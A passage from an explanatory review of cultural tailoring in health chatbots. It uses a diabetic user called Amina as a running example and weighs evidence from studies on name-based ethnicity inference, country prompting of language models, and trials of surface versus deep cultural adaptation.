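In a city where one in five people were South Asian, the same program would be right about 97% of the time. A name is therefore better evidence when the chatbot also knows where the user lives.

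Chatbots are also more likely than medical researchers to have only a person's first name. In *Use of name recognition software, census data and multiple imputation*, researchers working with cancer records noticed that the name list in the program Nam Pehchan included forenames such as "Mona", which are common in several ethnic groups. They ran the program on forenames and surnames separately so that they could give surnames more weight.

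Other results suggest that names can be a better guide to group membership. *Influence of Turkish origin on hematology reference intervals in the German population* cites a review in which name-based methods recognised between 67% and 95% of a group's members, and a newer method that sorts people in the UK into several ethnic groups with an average accuracy above 90%. Turkish surnames are especially informative because a 1934 reform required them to have a meaning in Turkish. But these methods are less accurate the more the people being classified differ from those whose names the developers studied.

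A full name can be good evidence of ethnicity in a country whose population researchers have studied, but a first name alone, such as "Amina", is much weaker evidence when someone types it into a chatbot that people use worldwide.

### Differences within a group

Even a correct label can cover people who need different advice. *Cancer incidence in the south Asian population of California, 1988–2000* notes that South Asians differ in national origin, religion, drinking, smoking, and how strictly vegetarian they are. A dietitian who knew only that a patient was South Asian wouldn't know whether to suggest chicken. The label "Indigenous" is even broader. Gran-Ruaz and colleagues point out that North America had more than 500 distinct Indigenous groups and over 50 languages when Europeans arrived.

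These examples show that people within a group vary, but not how that variation compares with the differences between groups. Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) estimated this for attitudes to chatbots in *From Chatbots to Confidants*, surveying 4,641 people in the same seven countries as in their study of personalisation and trust. After allowing for age, religion, social status and other demographic factors, country accounted for 4.2% to 6.1% of the remaining variation in how users rated chatbots for trust and privacy, benefits and use.

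If country accounts for 5% of the variation in an attitude, knowing a person's country reduces a chatbot's typical error in guessing it by about 2.5%, because √(1 − 0.05) ≈ 0.975.

All seven countries are wealthy and Western, so a survey that included Jordan or Nepal might find larger differences. Labels also predict some things much better than others. Whether someone is Muslim predicts whether they keep Ramadan far better than their country predicts whether they trust chatbots. The survey did find large differences in behaviour, with 59% of participants in the UK having used a chatbot for emotional support, compared with about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands.

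### Beliefs about causes and remedies

We can't tell from Amina's age, gender or ethnicity what she believes about her diabetes and its treatment. She might think it came from sugar, stress, her parents or God's will. She might see tablets as a cure, a last resort or a sign of failure. Each belief calls for a different conversation. For example, if she thinks the tablets have cured her, she may see no reason to change what she eats.

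A good objection to this claim is that researchers can learn what is common in a group and then use the label to decide who gets the adapted version. Naderbagi and colleagues describe an app about high blood pressure for people in India. Its developers recognised that people there often make decisions communally, so they added an animation of someone discussing the condition with family and friends. Once developers have learned this, it is useful to know that a user lives in rural India.

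A group label can lead to deep adaptation if someone has researched the group's culture. The label doesn't provide that research, and a language model that relies instead on what its training data associates with the group may be wrong. Even good research describes what is common in a group, and some users will be exceptions.

People also don't always want advice that fits their culture. In *The Typing Cure* (2024), a study of people who used language models for mental health support, participants said the recommendations often felt like translations of stereotypically American responses. Some found this unhelpful when they were in need, but it could also help, particularly with problems that carried a stigma in their own culture. A chatbot that inferred their background and repeated the usual local view would have removed that benefit.

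### The same greeting in different places

People in different places plausibly interpret friendliness differently, but there is little direct evidence for this. For their master's thesis, *Consumer Attitudes toward Retail Chatbots based on Anthropomorphic Attributes*, Suraiya and Rashid (2026) interviewed three people from Finland and three from Bangladesh. They showed each person two simulated chatbot conversations, one warm and empathetic and the other direct and professional.

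The Bangladeshi participants liked warmth and human touches such as the use of a name, and saw them as signs of care and respect. The Finnish participants preferred clear, efficient communication and sometimes found very emotional language unnatural. Their trust depended mostly on whether the chatbot could solve the problem.

Three people can't represent a country, and the two conversations differed in much more than the use of a name. Many of the participants also wanted a chatbot that could switch styles, which suggests that their preferences depended on the situation as well as on where they came from. The Swiss experiment with formal and informal "you" is another reason for caution, because people's ratings of the chatbot didn't match their stated preferences. Assuming that a Finnish user dislikes being greeted by name would be as much of a mistake as assuming that every user likes it.

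### Asking Amina

The earlier example of a Ramadan meal plan used a single figure for the chance that Amina fasts. But a chatbot that guesses this from her first name is making several assumptions. With invented probabilities, they might be:

- she is Muslim (85%)
- she usually fasts, if she is Muslim (80%)
- she will fast this year despite her diagnosis, if she usually does (60%)

0.85 × 0.80 × 0.60 ≈ 41%

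Each assumption is more likely to be true than false, but at least one of them is probably false. A meal plan built around fasting would be wrong for about six in ten such users. The last assumption matters most for her safety, and her name provides no information about it. Even if she mentioned that her family fasts, the chatbot wouldn't know what she had decided since her diagnosis.

A chatbot can avoid guessing from names by asking users. If it asks everyone with diabetes whether they ever go without food for part of the day, for religious or other reasons, it will also identify people whom a rule based on names would miss, such as a user called Emily who skips breakfast and lunch to lose weight.

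If Amina says yes, the chatbot could ask a few more questions about things a label can't reveal, such as what she thinks caused her diabetes, what worries her about treating it, and who cooks. She might answer that she wants to fast because her relatives would otherwise treat her as an invalid. The chatbot could then help her prepare for separate conversations with her doctor and her family.

Naderbagi and colleagues describe a similar attitude among researchers, called cultural humility. It means continuing to learn about other people and examine one's own assumptions, whereas "cultural competence" can imply that someone has finished learning. Asking takes the user's time, so a chatbot should ask only when the answer could change its advice.

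### Telling a model to answer like someone from a country

Language models can also adapt to a culture without any questions, if someone names the culture in the prompt. Researchers call this cultural prompting. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, ran the best-known test of it, which they later extended to GPT-4o. They gave five GPT models ten questions from international surveys of values, on subjects such as religion, trust and respect for authority. The answers place each model or country on a map with two axes. One runs from survival to self-expression, and the other from traditional to secular values. The distance between a model and a country is:

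d = √[(x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²]

where x₁ and y₁ are the model's position and x₂ and y₂ are the country's.

Without a country in the prompt, GPT-4o was culturally closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20) and furthest from Jordan (4.10). Telling it to answer as an average person born and living in each of 107 countries and territories reduced its average distance from 2.42 to 1.57. The distance fell to 0.36 for Jordan but rose to 2.43 for Finland. Across the five models, this cultural prompting failed to improve the match or made it worse for 19% to 29% of countries.

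GPT-4o's ordinary answers already matched Finland, so they had almost no room to improve. That can't explain the failure for Taiwan, which started at 2.40 and ended at 3.94.

Positions on this map are less precise than they look. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test without country prompts on 12 models from several parts of the world. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten were all on the self-expression side, so the Western lean seems real. But changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 0.11 units and another, the most extreme case, by 2.4. That larger shift is almost three times the average improvement Tao and colleagues got with GPT-4o by naming a country in the prompt.

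Nguyen and Ahmad also compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between prompt wordings) ÷ variation between models

The ratio was above 1 for 42% of the measurable combinations of model and question. Models that all give similar answers also produce a high ratio, so this is more reason to doubt small differences between models than to doubt that they lean the same way.

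Tao and colleagues asked models to play a person from a country, which is different from telling a model where its user comes from. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*. They gave four newer models 101 World Values Survey questions, covering 13 countries. One prompt said "I am from" the country, another told the model to answer as if it were from there, and a third asked how someone from there would answer. The table uses their averages to show how much of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the survey each prompt closed.

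| Model | "I am from…" | Answer as if from there | Predict someone's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2% | 9% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 16% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −2% | 6% | 11% |

These percentages make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Each model gave one answer per question, while people in every country gave a range of answers, so even the best possible answer would differ from some of theirs.

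Still, stating the user's country had little effect. That isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who says they are from Egypt hasn't asked the chatbot to adopt the average Egyptian's opinions. Asking for a prediction worked best for three of the models, which suggests that they have learned more about other countries than they normally use. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that similarly found that models could recognise that countries have different values but often failed to adjust their advice.

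The models also did much better on some subjects than others, coming closest to the surveys on religion, while all four had trouble with trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the high level of trust in China. A country label seems to be a poor guide to such trust, which matters for health advice because a person's trust in hospitals and officials may affect whether they take a tablet.

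*CAReDiO* (2025) reports a more positive result for role-play. Telling GPT-5 to play someone from the country raised its average cultural alignment score across 14 countries from about 2.2 to 4.5. But a model can match a national culture well and still be wrong about the person it is talking to. The closer it gets to the national average, the worse it will suit users who are far from it.

Naming a country can help a model answer correctly, but it can also lead to stereotypes. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is. GPT-4o answered "orange", but when asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly answered "green". In the paper's tests, adding "I live in" and a country's name made models better at choosing the locally correct answer. When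 the models wrote stories, the same addition led to more stereotypes, and most models' stories became more alike.

Researchers are trying to avoid this trade-off by changing a model's internal activity directly. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), the best version of this method won 48% of comparisons for faithfulness to a culture, against 24% for naming the country in the prompt. Someone has to choose the culture, so the method doesn't help when the chatbot has guessed a user's background wrongly.

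### Health and personal advice

Survey questions poorly reflect the advice people ask for. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 52 real health questions and 60 invented users from six cultures, including Afghan, Nepali and Māori. Users from the same culture followed different norms. For example, one might leave medical decisions to older relatives while another preferred to decide alone. The models could read earlier conversations that revealed these preferences, and another model checked whether the advice took them into account.

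With the conversations available, GPT-5.2 accommodated 6.5% of the norms that users followed and 51.7% of those they avoided. The second figure was already 47.3% without any information about the user, because GPT-5.2's ordinary advice suited people who didn't follow their culture's norms. Even when given each user's norms outright, GPT-5.2 accommodated only 22.2% of the norms that users followed.

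The low scores may partly reflect a demanding test, since a good answer about a rash may not need to mention every relevant norm. GPT-5.2 also wrote the checklists and did the marking, and it agreed with human annotators only 62% to 64% of the time. Still, telling a chatbot about a culture may not be enough, because a model can have the right information and leave it out of the advice.

Role-play has a different weakness when people want help with relationships. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.5, on 600 questions about friends, family, partners and work. In one condition, a model answered in English while playing a native speaker of another language. In the other, it received and answered the question in that language, and the researchers translated the reply.

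The role-played answers used more positive and friendly words, but they were less concrete and paid less attention to the other person's feelings. Role-play also made the models more likely to recommend confrontation when they had to choose a course of action. This looks a lot like surface adaptation. Won and Hu caution that they didn't ask native speakers which advice was better, so the answers written in the other language may not be more faithful to its speakers.

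Won and Hu also cite work by Liu and colleagues, which suggests that simple role-play prompts may not be enough for culturally sensitive emotional support. *Guiding Language Models to Be More Empathetic* (2026) describes an alternative for counselling in Bangladesh that gives models expert-written examples and has them consider religion, family relationships and social expectations before replying. The prompt therefore supplies cultural knowledge directly instead of relying on the word "Bangladesh" to elicit it.

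Another option is to describe the person's values instead of their group. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) explores this approach for predicting survey answers. A chatbot would need to learn those values by asking the user questions.

### When surface fit is enough

Many requests have little to do with culture. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests models on facts that vary from place to place, such as mains voltage and tax dates. These answers don't depend on anyone's beliefs, so a country label is the right information to give the model. If Amina asks whether 7 is a high blood sugar reading, the answer depends on which units her meter uses, and her country is a good clue.

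Surface changes can also be enough when people already accept the advice and only need it in a form they can use. *Iterative Adaptation of a Maternal Nutrition Videos mHealth Intervention Across Countries* describes a set of nutrition videos for mothers whose developers changed almost nothing except visible features such as the food, climate and communities. Viewers responded well, which fits the claim that surface structure increases acceptance but doesn't show whether anyone's diet changed. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, which is about working with Asian American families, also allows that superficial changes may sometimes be enough.

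Deep adaptation also has risks. Gran-Ruaz and colleagues warn that changing a therapy to fit a group's values may accidentally remove the part that makes it work. Movsisyan and colleagues mention programmes that failed in a new setting despite extensive adaptation. *Parent Training Programs for Ethnic Minorities* notes there is no rule that every proven programme should be adapted.

A designer can often tell how much to adapt an answer by imagining the same question from someone with different beliefs or a different household. The amount of sugar in a cup of tea doesn't depend on who asks, but advice on how to cut down may need to change if Amina offers the tea to every guest.

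## Whether deeper cultural adaptation works better

Most health programmes that adapt to a culture make only surface changes. Breckin, Sattar and colleagues (2026) write in *Cultural Adaptations of Healthcare Interventions* that adaptations often amount to little more than translated materials. They cite a recent review which found that Britain's NHS Diabetes Prevention Programme was not meeting the needs of minority ethnic groups. Deep adaptation takes far more work, because researchers have to learn how a community understands an illness and then rewrite the programme to fit.

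Researchers can test whether deeper adaptation is worth the extra work by giving some people a surface-adapted version of a programme and others a deep-adapted version. *Effect of Cultural Adaptation of a Smartphone-Based Self-Help Programme on Its Acceptability* (Heim, Burchert and colleagues, 2024) reports such a comparison among Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland and Germany.

### Two versions of a self-help app

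They used Step-by-Step, the mental health programme that other researchers had adapted for young adults in China and Macao. It is an illustrated course, not a chatbot. Over an introduction and five sessions, a character tells the story of his recovery, and a cartoon doctor teaches skills such as managing stress and planning enjoyable activities.

Both groups used the app in Albanian. For the surface version, Albanian speakers read the translation and commented on its content, pictures and exercises. The deep version also drew on an earlier study of how Albanian-speaking immigrants in Switzerland understood distress. Participants saw suffering as a normal part of life that comes from God or fate. They thought people couldn't cure it and had to bear it with endurance, or *durim*. Someone who believes this may see little point in an app that offers to help them recover.

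The deep version had three additions. The last column of the table gives invented equivalents for Amina.

| Addition | In the app | For Amina |
|---|---|---|
| Idioms of distress | Expressions the community uses for suffering | Her family's own words for feeling weak or shaky |
| A different rationale | An exercise that explained the treatment in a way that fitted local beliefs about distress | An explanation of why food matters even if God decides who falls ill |
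| Family-centred goals | A task about how using the app could benefit the user's family or community | Staying well enough to cook for her grandchildren |

Heim and colleagues expected these changes to weaken the belief that health depends on fate, and so to reduce symptoms. They also expected people to feel that they and the programme were working together, which would keep them using it. They predicted that the benefit would be largest for people who had kept more of their original culture and adopted less of the Swiss or German one.

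They couldn't test any of this properly, because almost everyone dropped out.

| Stage | Surface version | Deep version |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the version | 112 | 110 |
| Finished the initial questionnaires | 47 | 50 |
| Finished the introduction | 24 | 23 |
| Finished session three | 5 | 6 |
| Finished session five | 4 | 5 |
| Completed the assessment after the programme | 9 | 9 |

Only 18 of the 222 participants completed the final assessment, too few to draw useful conclusions about symptoms. The trial also provides little evidence about whether deep adaptation kept people using the app. The odds of finishing session three were 1.2 times as high with the deep version, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 4.2, so deep adaptation could have quadrupled the odds or cut them by more than half.

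Most of the dropouts also never saw what made the versions different, since 125 people left during the initial questionnaires, 80 of them during the first one. A more informative comparison includes only the 97 people who got past that stage. Among them, 51% of the surface group and 46% of the deep group finished the introduction, which contained most of the deep material. The interval around that gap runs from 25 percentage points in favour of the surface version to 15 in favour of the deep one. The deep version's introduction also had two extra tasks, so even a real difference might have come from its length.

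Heim and colleagues conclude that deep adaptation didn't considerably reduce dropout. That is fair if "considerably" means lowering it to the level in Lebanon, where 65% of Lebanese participants and 46% of Syrian refugees dropped out of trials of the same programme. But trained helpers in Lebanon contacted every user weekly, while the helpers in this trial only answered questions. A weekly call from a person may do more to reduce dropout than either kind of adaptation.

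The trial also gives a reason not to rely on what people say about a programme. Albanian associations responded very positively when the researchers presented the project, but only eight of the 145 people who said how they had heard about the study named an association or an information event.

People within a community differ, even when researchers have studied it carefully. About a quarter of the participants who gave their background were born in Switzerland or Germany, and earlier work by Heim and colleagues had found large differences between generations. They suspect that a German or French version would have attracted more people whose parents had immigrated.

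### What the reviews compare

Reviews of many studies have found more support for adaptation. Heim and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that compared adapted and unadapted versions of the same psychological treatments and found that the adapted versions worked better, with an effect of g = 0.52. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.52 means the average person who got the adapted version did better than about 70% of those who got the original.

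That would be a large benefit for a change in how a treatment is presented, but the estimate comes from only a few studies. It also compares adaptation with no adaptation, which the Albanian trial didn't do. If an adapted treatment is in the patient's first language and the original isn't, much of the benefit could come from the translation, and deep adaptation might add a lot or nothing.

Breckin and colleagues describe a review of culturally adapted mental health programmes for young people. It found that programmes with only surface changes had outcomes similar to those of control groups. The reviewers argued that deep adaptation may be necessary when a programme conflicts with a group's norms.

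The meaning of this finding depends on what the control groups received. If they got the original programme, surface changes added nothing to it. If they got no programme, the surface-adapted programmes didn't work at all, and the originals might not have worked either. The finding also doesn't show that deep changes work better, which would require comparing deep and surface versions directly, preferably in the same trial. Teams with the resources to spend months working with a community may also have better-trained staff or longer programmes, so researchers comparing separate studies could mistake the effects of those advantages for effects of the adaptation.

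Some of the literature is unclear about the overall effect. *An Ubuntu-guided large language model framework for cognitive behavioral mental health dialogue* (Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues, 2026) describes the findings of a publication by Spanhel and colleagues in two different ways. One passage cites it as showing that adapting digital mental health programmes can improve acceptability and engagement but doesn't consistently improve clinical outcomes. Another cites it as showing that adapted programmes are moderately more effective. These could both be true if adaptation helps on average but not in every study.

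Results also differ between individual trials. Heim and colleagues describe an online depression programme that had a medium-sized effect among Dutch people. When researchers adapted it for Turkish immigrants in the Netherlands, they found no significant improvement over a control group. By the end of the programme, 42% of the Turkish participants had dropped out, compared with 17% in the Dutch study. Nobody gave Turkish participants the unadapted programme, so the adaptation may have helped somewhat, but not enough to produce a significant improvement.

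Studies with more encouraging results often lack a comparison group. Forane and colleagues mention Project Yes, a set of single-session online exercises that researchers adapted with young people and health workers in San Antonio. Participants felt less hopeless and hated themselves less afterwards, and more of them finished than in earlier programmes. But without a group that used the original exercises, we can't tell how much the adaptation contributed.

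### Adding culture to advice that already fits the person

A chatbot can ask Amina what she eats, what she believes and what gets in her way, and match its content to her answers. Comparing cultural material with this kind of tailoring may be more useful than comparing it with generic advice, because the material is only worth adding if it improves on the tailoring.

Kreuter, Sugg-Skinner and colleagues came close to testing whether deeper cultural adaptation works better in *Cultural tailoring for mammography and fruit and vegetable intake*, a study of low-income African-American women at urban public health centres. Some women received magazines tailored to their behaviour, and others received magazines tailored to both their behaviour and their culture. *Effectiveness of Cultural Adaptations of Interventions Aimed at Smoking Cessation, Diet*, a 2013 systematic review, classes this cultural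 tailoring as deep adaptation. After six months, the women who got both kinds of tailoring had increased their fruit and vegetable consumption more than those who got behavioural tailoring alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The same review found little benefit from changing who delivers the advice. In a trial by Campbell and colleagues, a health bulletin with spiritual messages worked no better coming from a pastor than from an expert. Elder and colleagues added visits or calls from lay health advisers to tailored printed materials. The advisers gave the same information as the materials, and the main outcomes were no better after 12 weeks. This fits the idea that surface changes have little effect on behaviour, although neither trial compared them with deep ones.

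Romeike, Lechner and colleagues (2016), a Dutch team, designed a more precise form of cultural tailoring. *Development of a computer-tailored nutrition and physical activity intervention for lower-educated women* describes their brochures for women of Dutch, Turkish and Moroccan origin. A computer assembled each brochure from a stock of messages, based on a woman's answers about her habits, beliefs and difficulties. One version used only these answers, while the other was also tailored to her ethnic identity, meaning how strongly she identified with an ethnic group.

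The researchers asked women of Turkish or Moroccan origin how far they agreed with six statements, such as "Above all I feel Turkish". This avoids one weakness of demographic tailoring, the assumption that every Turkish woman has the same attachment to Turkish culture. Women with high scores got brochures with traditional colours and patterns, role models in traditional dress, and more references to customs and food, while those with low scores got a brochure much like the standard one. Dutch women got a "traditional" or "modern" version, based on their views about housework and parenting and how often they ate Dutch dishes.

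One of the messages is about how to refuse food from a host, a problem Amina might have. The standard version said that refusing isn't impolite if you explain that you are thinking of your health. The version for women with a strong Turkish or Moroccan identity said that refusing is impolite, but that people might understand if you mention your health. The cultural version described the difficulty more honestly but gave almost the same advice. A deeper change might have been to suggest accepting the food but eating little of it, or asking a relative to warn the host beforehand.

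The brochures for strongly identifying women also said that looking after one's health is important in Islam. In earlier focus groups, Turkish and Moroccan participants had mentioned religious factors as obstacles to eating well or exercising. But Turkish women who were shown drafts found the references to religious rules offensive and irrelevant. They also disliked that every role model in the traditional version wore a headscarf. Romeike and colleagues removed some of the religious text and images from the Turkish version.

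People may say that religion affects what they eat and still not want a health brochure to mention it, a distinction a designer could easily miss. Similarly, if a chatbot has information that Amina fasts, she may still not want it to cite religion as a reason to eat more vegetables.

Romeike and colleagues planned to test the brochures on 1,000 women, who would receive the standard tailored version, the version also tailored to identity, or general advice. The trial's entry in the Dutch registry Onderzoek met mensen lists fruit, vegetables, snacks and exercise as the main outcomes, with follow-ups for nine months. It lists no results, so the programme shows how to tailor by ethnic identity but not whether doing so changes what people eat.

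Even if the trial went to plan, it could easily have missed a benefit from identity tailoring. The researchers wanted 250 women per group after dropout, about half of them Turkish or Moroccan. With 125 Turkish or Moroccan women in each group, the trial would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations between the two tailored versions, which is larger than the 0.3 they hoped to detect between either version and general advice.

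### A chatbot called Ebony

In *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026) tested cultural tailoring with a scripted chatbot that invites Black women in the United States to book a mammogram. They worked with Cierra Sisters, a support organisation for Black women with breast cancer. Its founder chose the chatbot's picture, and a member of an earlier focus group suggested the name Ebony.

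Ebony had four versions: she was either a doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and spoke either directly ("you", "now") or politely ("would you like to…?"). A fifth version, the control, had no name, picture or first-person language. The researchers randomly assigned 494 Black women aged 40 to 74 to see an animation of one version's opening messages. The women then rated how much they trusted the chatbot and how likely they were to use it to book a mammogram.

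| Version | Trust (1 to 5) | Intention to use (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

The polite doctor scored highest on both trust and intention, and Langevin and colleagues recommend it with some caution, but the evidence is weak. Neither trust (p = 0.29) nor intention (p = 0.07) differed significantly across the five versions. In a direct comparison, the polite doctor did score significantly higher than the control on both ratings (p = 0.04 each), but five versions make ten possible pairs for each rating, and about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance.

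The researchers had aimed for 535 women and estimated that the smaller sample left them with 76% power. Comparisons between individual versions had much less power. With about 100 women per version, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, or 0.27 points of trust.

The effect of politeness is particularly hard to interpret. Women who saw the polite versions were slightly keener to use the chatbot (p = 0.05), but they didn't rate it as significantly more polite or less direct than the other women. Any difference they noticed may have been in warmth. In written comments, 15 of 91 women who saw the polite doctor called it warm, caring or friendly, compared with 2 of 109 in the control group.

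More importantly, this experiment can't isolate the effect of cultural tailoring. Ebony was a Black woman in all four persona versions, which differed only in her job and manner, and the control had no character. If people trusted Ebony more than the control, they may have liked talking to a Black woman, or they may have preferred talking to anyone over reading a notice. Researchers would need a version with a character of another or unstated ethnicity to separate these explanations. The control also included facts about how breast cancer affects Black women, so its content was already partly tailored.

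Combining the four Ebony groups gives a more precise comparison with the control. On average, Ebony raised trust by about 0.15 points (interval roughly 0.01 to 0.30) and intention by 0.10 points (interval −0.15 to 0.34). Adding a character may have increased trust a little. In the Conversea experiment, by contrast, personalisation clearly raised intentions but not trust.

A small gain in trust probably wouldn't lead to many more mammograms. In one of the paper's models, each extra point of trust was associated with a 16 percentage point higher chance of saying "very likely" to use the chatbot. If that link were entirely causal, a 0.15-point gain in trust would raise the chance by about 2.4 percentage points. Some of those additional women would not book a mammogram, and some who booked would not go.

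The women's comments are more informative about cultural tailoring than their ratings. Many were pleased to see a Black character, and one woman in the control group asked for one. Others found Ebony patronising or stereotyped. The name bothered more people when she was a doctor (11 comments) than when she was a survivor (five). One woman was uncomfortable with "Dr. Ebony" and thought "Dr. Melissa" or "Dr. Joan" would have been just as effective.

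Involving the community didn't prevent this, because one focus group member and one founder can't speak for every Black woman. High ratings from people who felt recognised and low ratings from people who felt stereotyped may also have partly cancelled out in the average. A chatbot that let each user choose its name and picture, or do without them, might please both groups.

Some women objected to the breast cancer survivor persona for a different reason. It said a mammogram had saved its life, but a chatbot can't have had breast cancer. Matching a user's background can make a chatbot less trustworthy if it has to claim experiences it never had.

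Several comments also asked for more depth. Ebony told women that Black women die of breast cancer at a higher rate than White women, and one participant wanted her to explain the environmental, economic and systemic reasons instead of leaving people to assume "some flaw in being a Black woman". A different picture wouldn't have met that objection. Langevin and colleagues suggest that women may have felt targeted because the tailoring was superficial and they couldn't discuss anything with the chatbot.

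### A therapy chatbot based on Ubuntu

Forane and colleagues went much further in adapting a chatbot for South Africa. They started from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They considered its usual form too focused on the individual for societies that emphasise community, so they combined it with Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person's wellbeing depends on their relationships with others.

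The surface changes include simpler language, greetings such as "Sawubona", and respectful titles such as "Mama" and "Tata". The deep changes reinterpret two of the therapy's main techniques in terms of community, spirituality and connection with others. Behavioural activation encourages people with depression to do things that may improve their mood, and cognitive restructuring helps them question negative thoughts. For example, an ordinary chatbot might suggest a walk, while an adapted one might suggest helping a neighbour. If a user thinks "I'm a burden", the adapted chatbot might talk about what their family gains from having them there.

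Forane and colleagues rewrote a set of training conversations along these lines and trained a language model on them. They evaluated the model with case studies informed by expert advice and with UniEval, a program that scores the quality of generated text. They also measured how well the model followed the therapy and how well its language fitted the culture. Clinical psychologists supervised and reviewed the model. The researchers report that it responded with empathy and met the therapeutic and cultural aims.

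No users have tested the chatbot in live conversations. The evaluation was a necessary first step and shows that the chatbot can produce the kind of reply its designers wanted, but not whether a depressed student in Johannesburg would trust those replies, come back the next day or feel better after a month. The psychologists' review is useful for spotting dangerous or clumsy advice, but they had helped to guide the work, and a professional's idea of what suits a culture may differ from a patient's. Such a review can miss objections like those the Turkish women had to the Dutch brochures.

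Forane and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for cultural adaptation is mixed, but give three reasons for changing the therapy itself. They think translation can't fix a conflict between individualistic therapy and communal values. Stigma keeps many South Africans from seeking help, so people first have to be willing to use a programme. And most earlier adaptations made only surface changes, so their disappointing results aren't evidence against deeper ones.

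The last point is reasonable, but it also means the favourable evidence from earlier adaptations doesn't support this one. The Albanian trial weakens the argument about engagement, because researchers there had the same hope and most people left before seeing the deep material. The claim about values depends on the user. Someone who is depressed because of relatives' constant demands may not want a chatbot that sends them back to the family for support. "African" is also a very broad label, and a chatbot that applies Ubuntu to everyone in South Africa would make the same kind of assumption as one that guesses Amina's beliefs from her name.

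### The missing comparison

Researchers have tested several parts of the problem separately, but nobody seems to have compared name use, demographic tailoring and deep cultural adaptation in one chatbot trial.

| Comparison | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
| Name or no name | A robot receptionist with a fixed script, but no large trial with a chatbot |
| Name and memory together | Imagined conversations with Conversea |
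| Demographic tailoring or none | Political messages and fundraising posts by language models |
| A culturally matched character or no character | Animations of a breast-screening chatbot |
| Surface or deep adaptation | A self-help app that almost everyone stopped using |
| Deep adaptation of a chatbot | Expert and automatic evaluation, without users |

These results can't replace a direct comparison, because the studies differ in their topics, participants and outcomes. A three-point gain in support for a policy, for example, has no obvious equivalent in mammograms received or vegetables eaten.

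A single trial could vary all three features independently. People with diabetes from one well-studied community would all use a chatbot in their preferred language. The versions would differ in whether the chatbot uses the person's name, whether its examples and pictures match their demographic group, and whether its explanations and remedies fit the community's understanding of diabetes. This makes eight versions, but about 784 people completing the trial would be enough to detect an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations for each feature, as in the proposed test of names and memory.

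Dropout then determines whether the trial is feasible. The researchers would have to recruit about 1,450 people if as many stayed as among the Syrian refugees in Lebanon, but about 9,700 if as few stayed as in the Albanian trial. Health services can sometimes reach that many people. *Interventions for COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy* describes a trial in which Lieu and colleagues randomly assigned 8,287 Black and Latino older adults to usual care, standard messages about vaccination, or messages that also covered concerns such as cost and immigration status. Researchers could also treat dropout as an outcome, since a main purpose of deep adaptation is to keep people engaged.

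The versions would have to be similar in length and warmth. The researchers would also have to check what the chatbot wrote, since GPT-5.2 often failed to accommodate users' cultural norms even when it was given them. If a deep version did no better than a generic one, the reason might be that the model had not followed its instructions.

Researchers could usefully add a version that has no built-in information about the community and asks people about their beliefs, household and worries before giving advice. If it did as well as the deep version, a designer could skip months of research into each community. But the deep version might do better, because people don't always mention things that everyone around them takes for granted. For example, Amina might never think to tell a chatbot that she can't refuse a second helping unless someone who knew her community had programmed it to ask.
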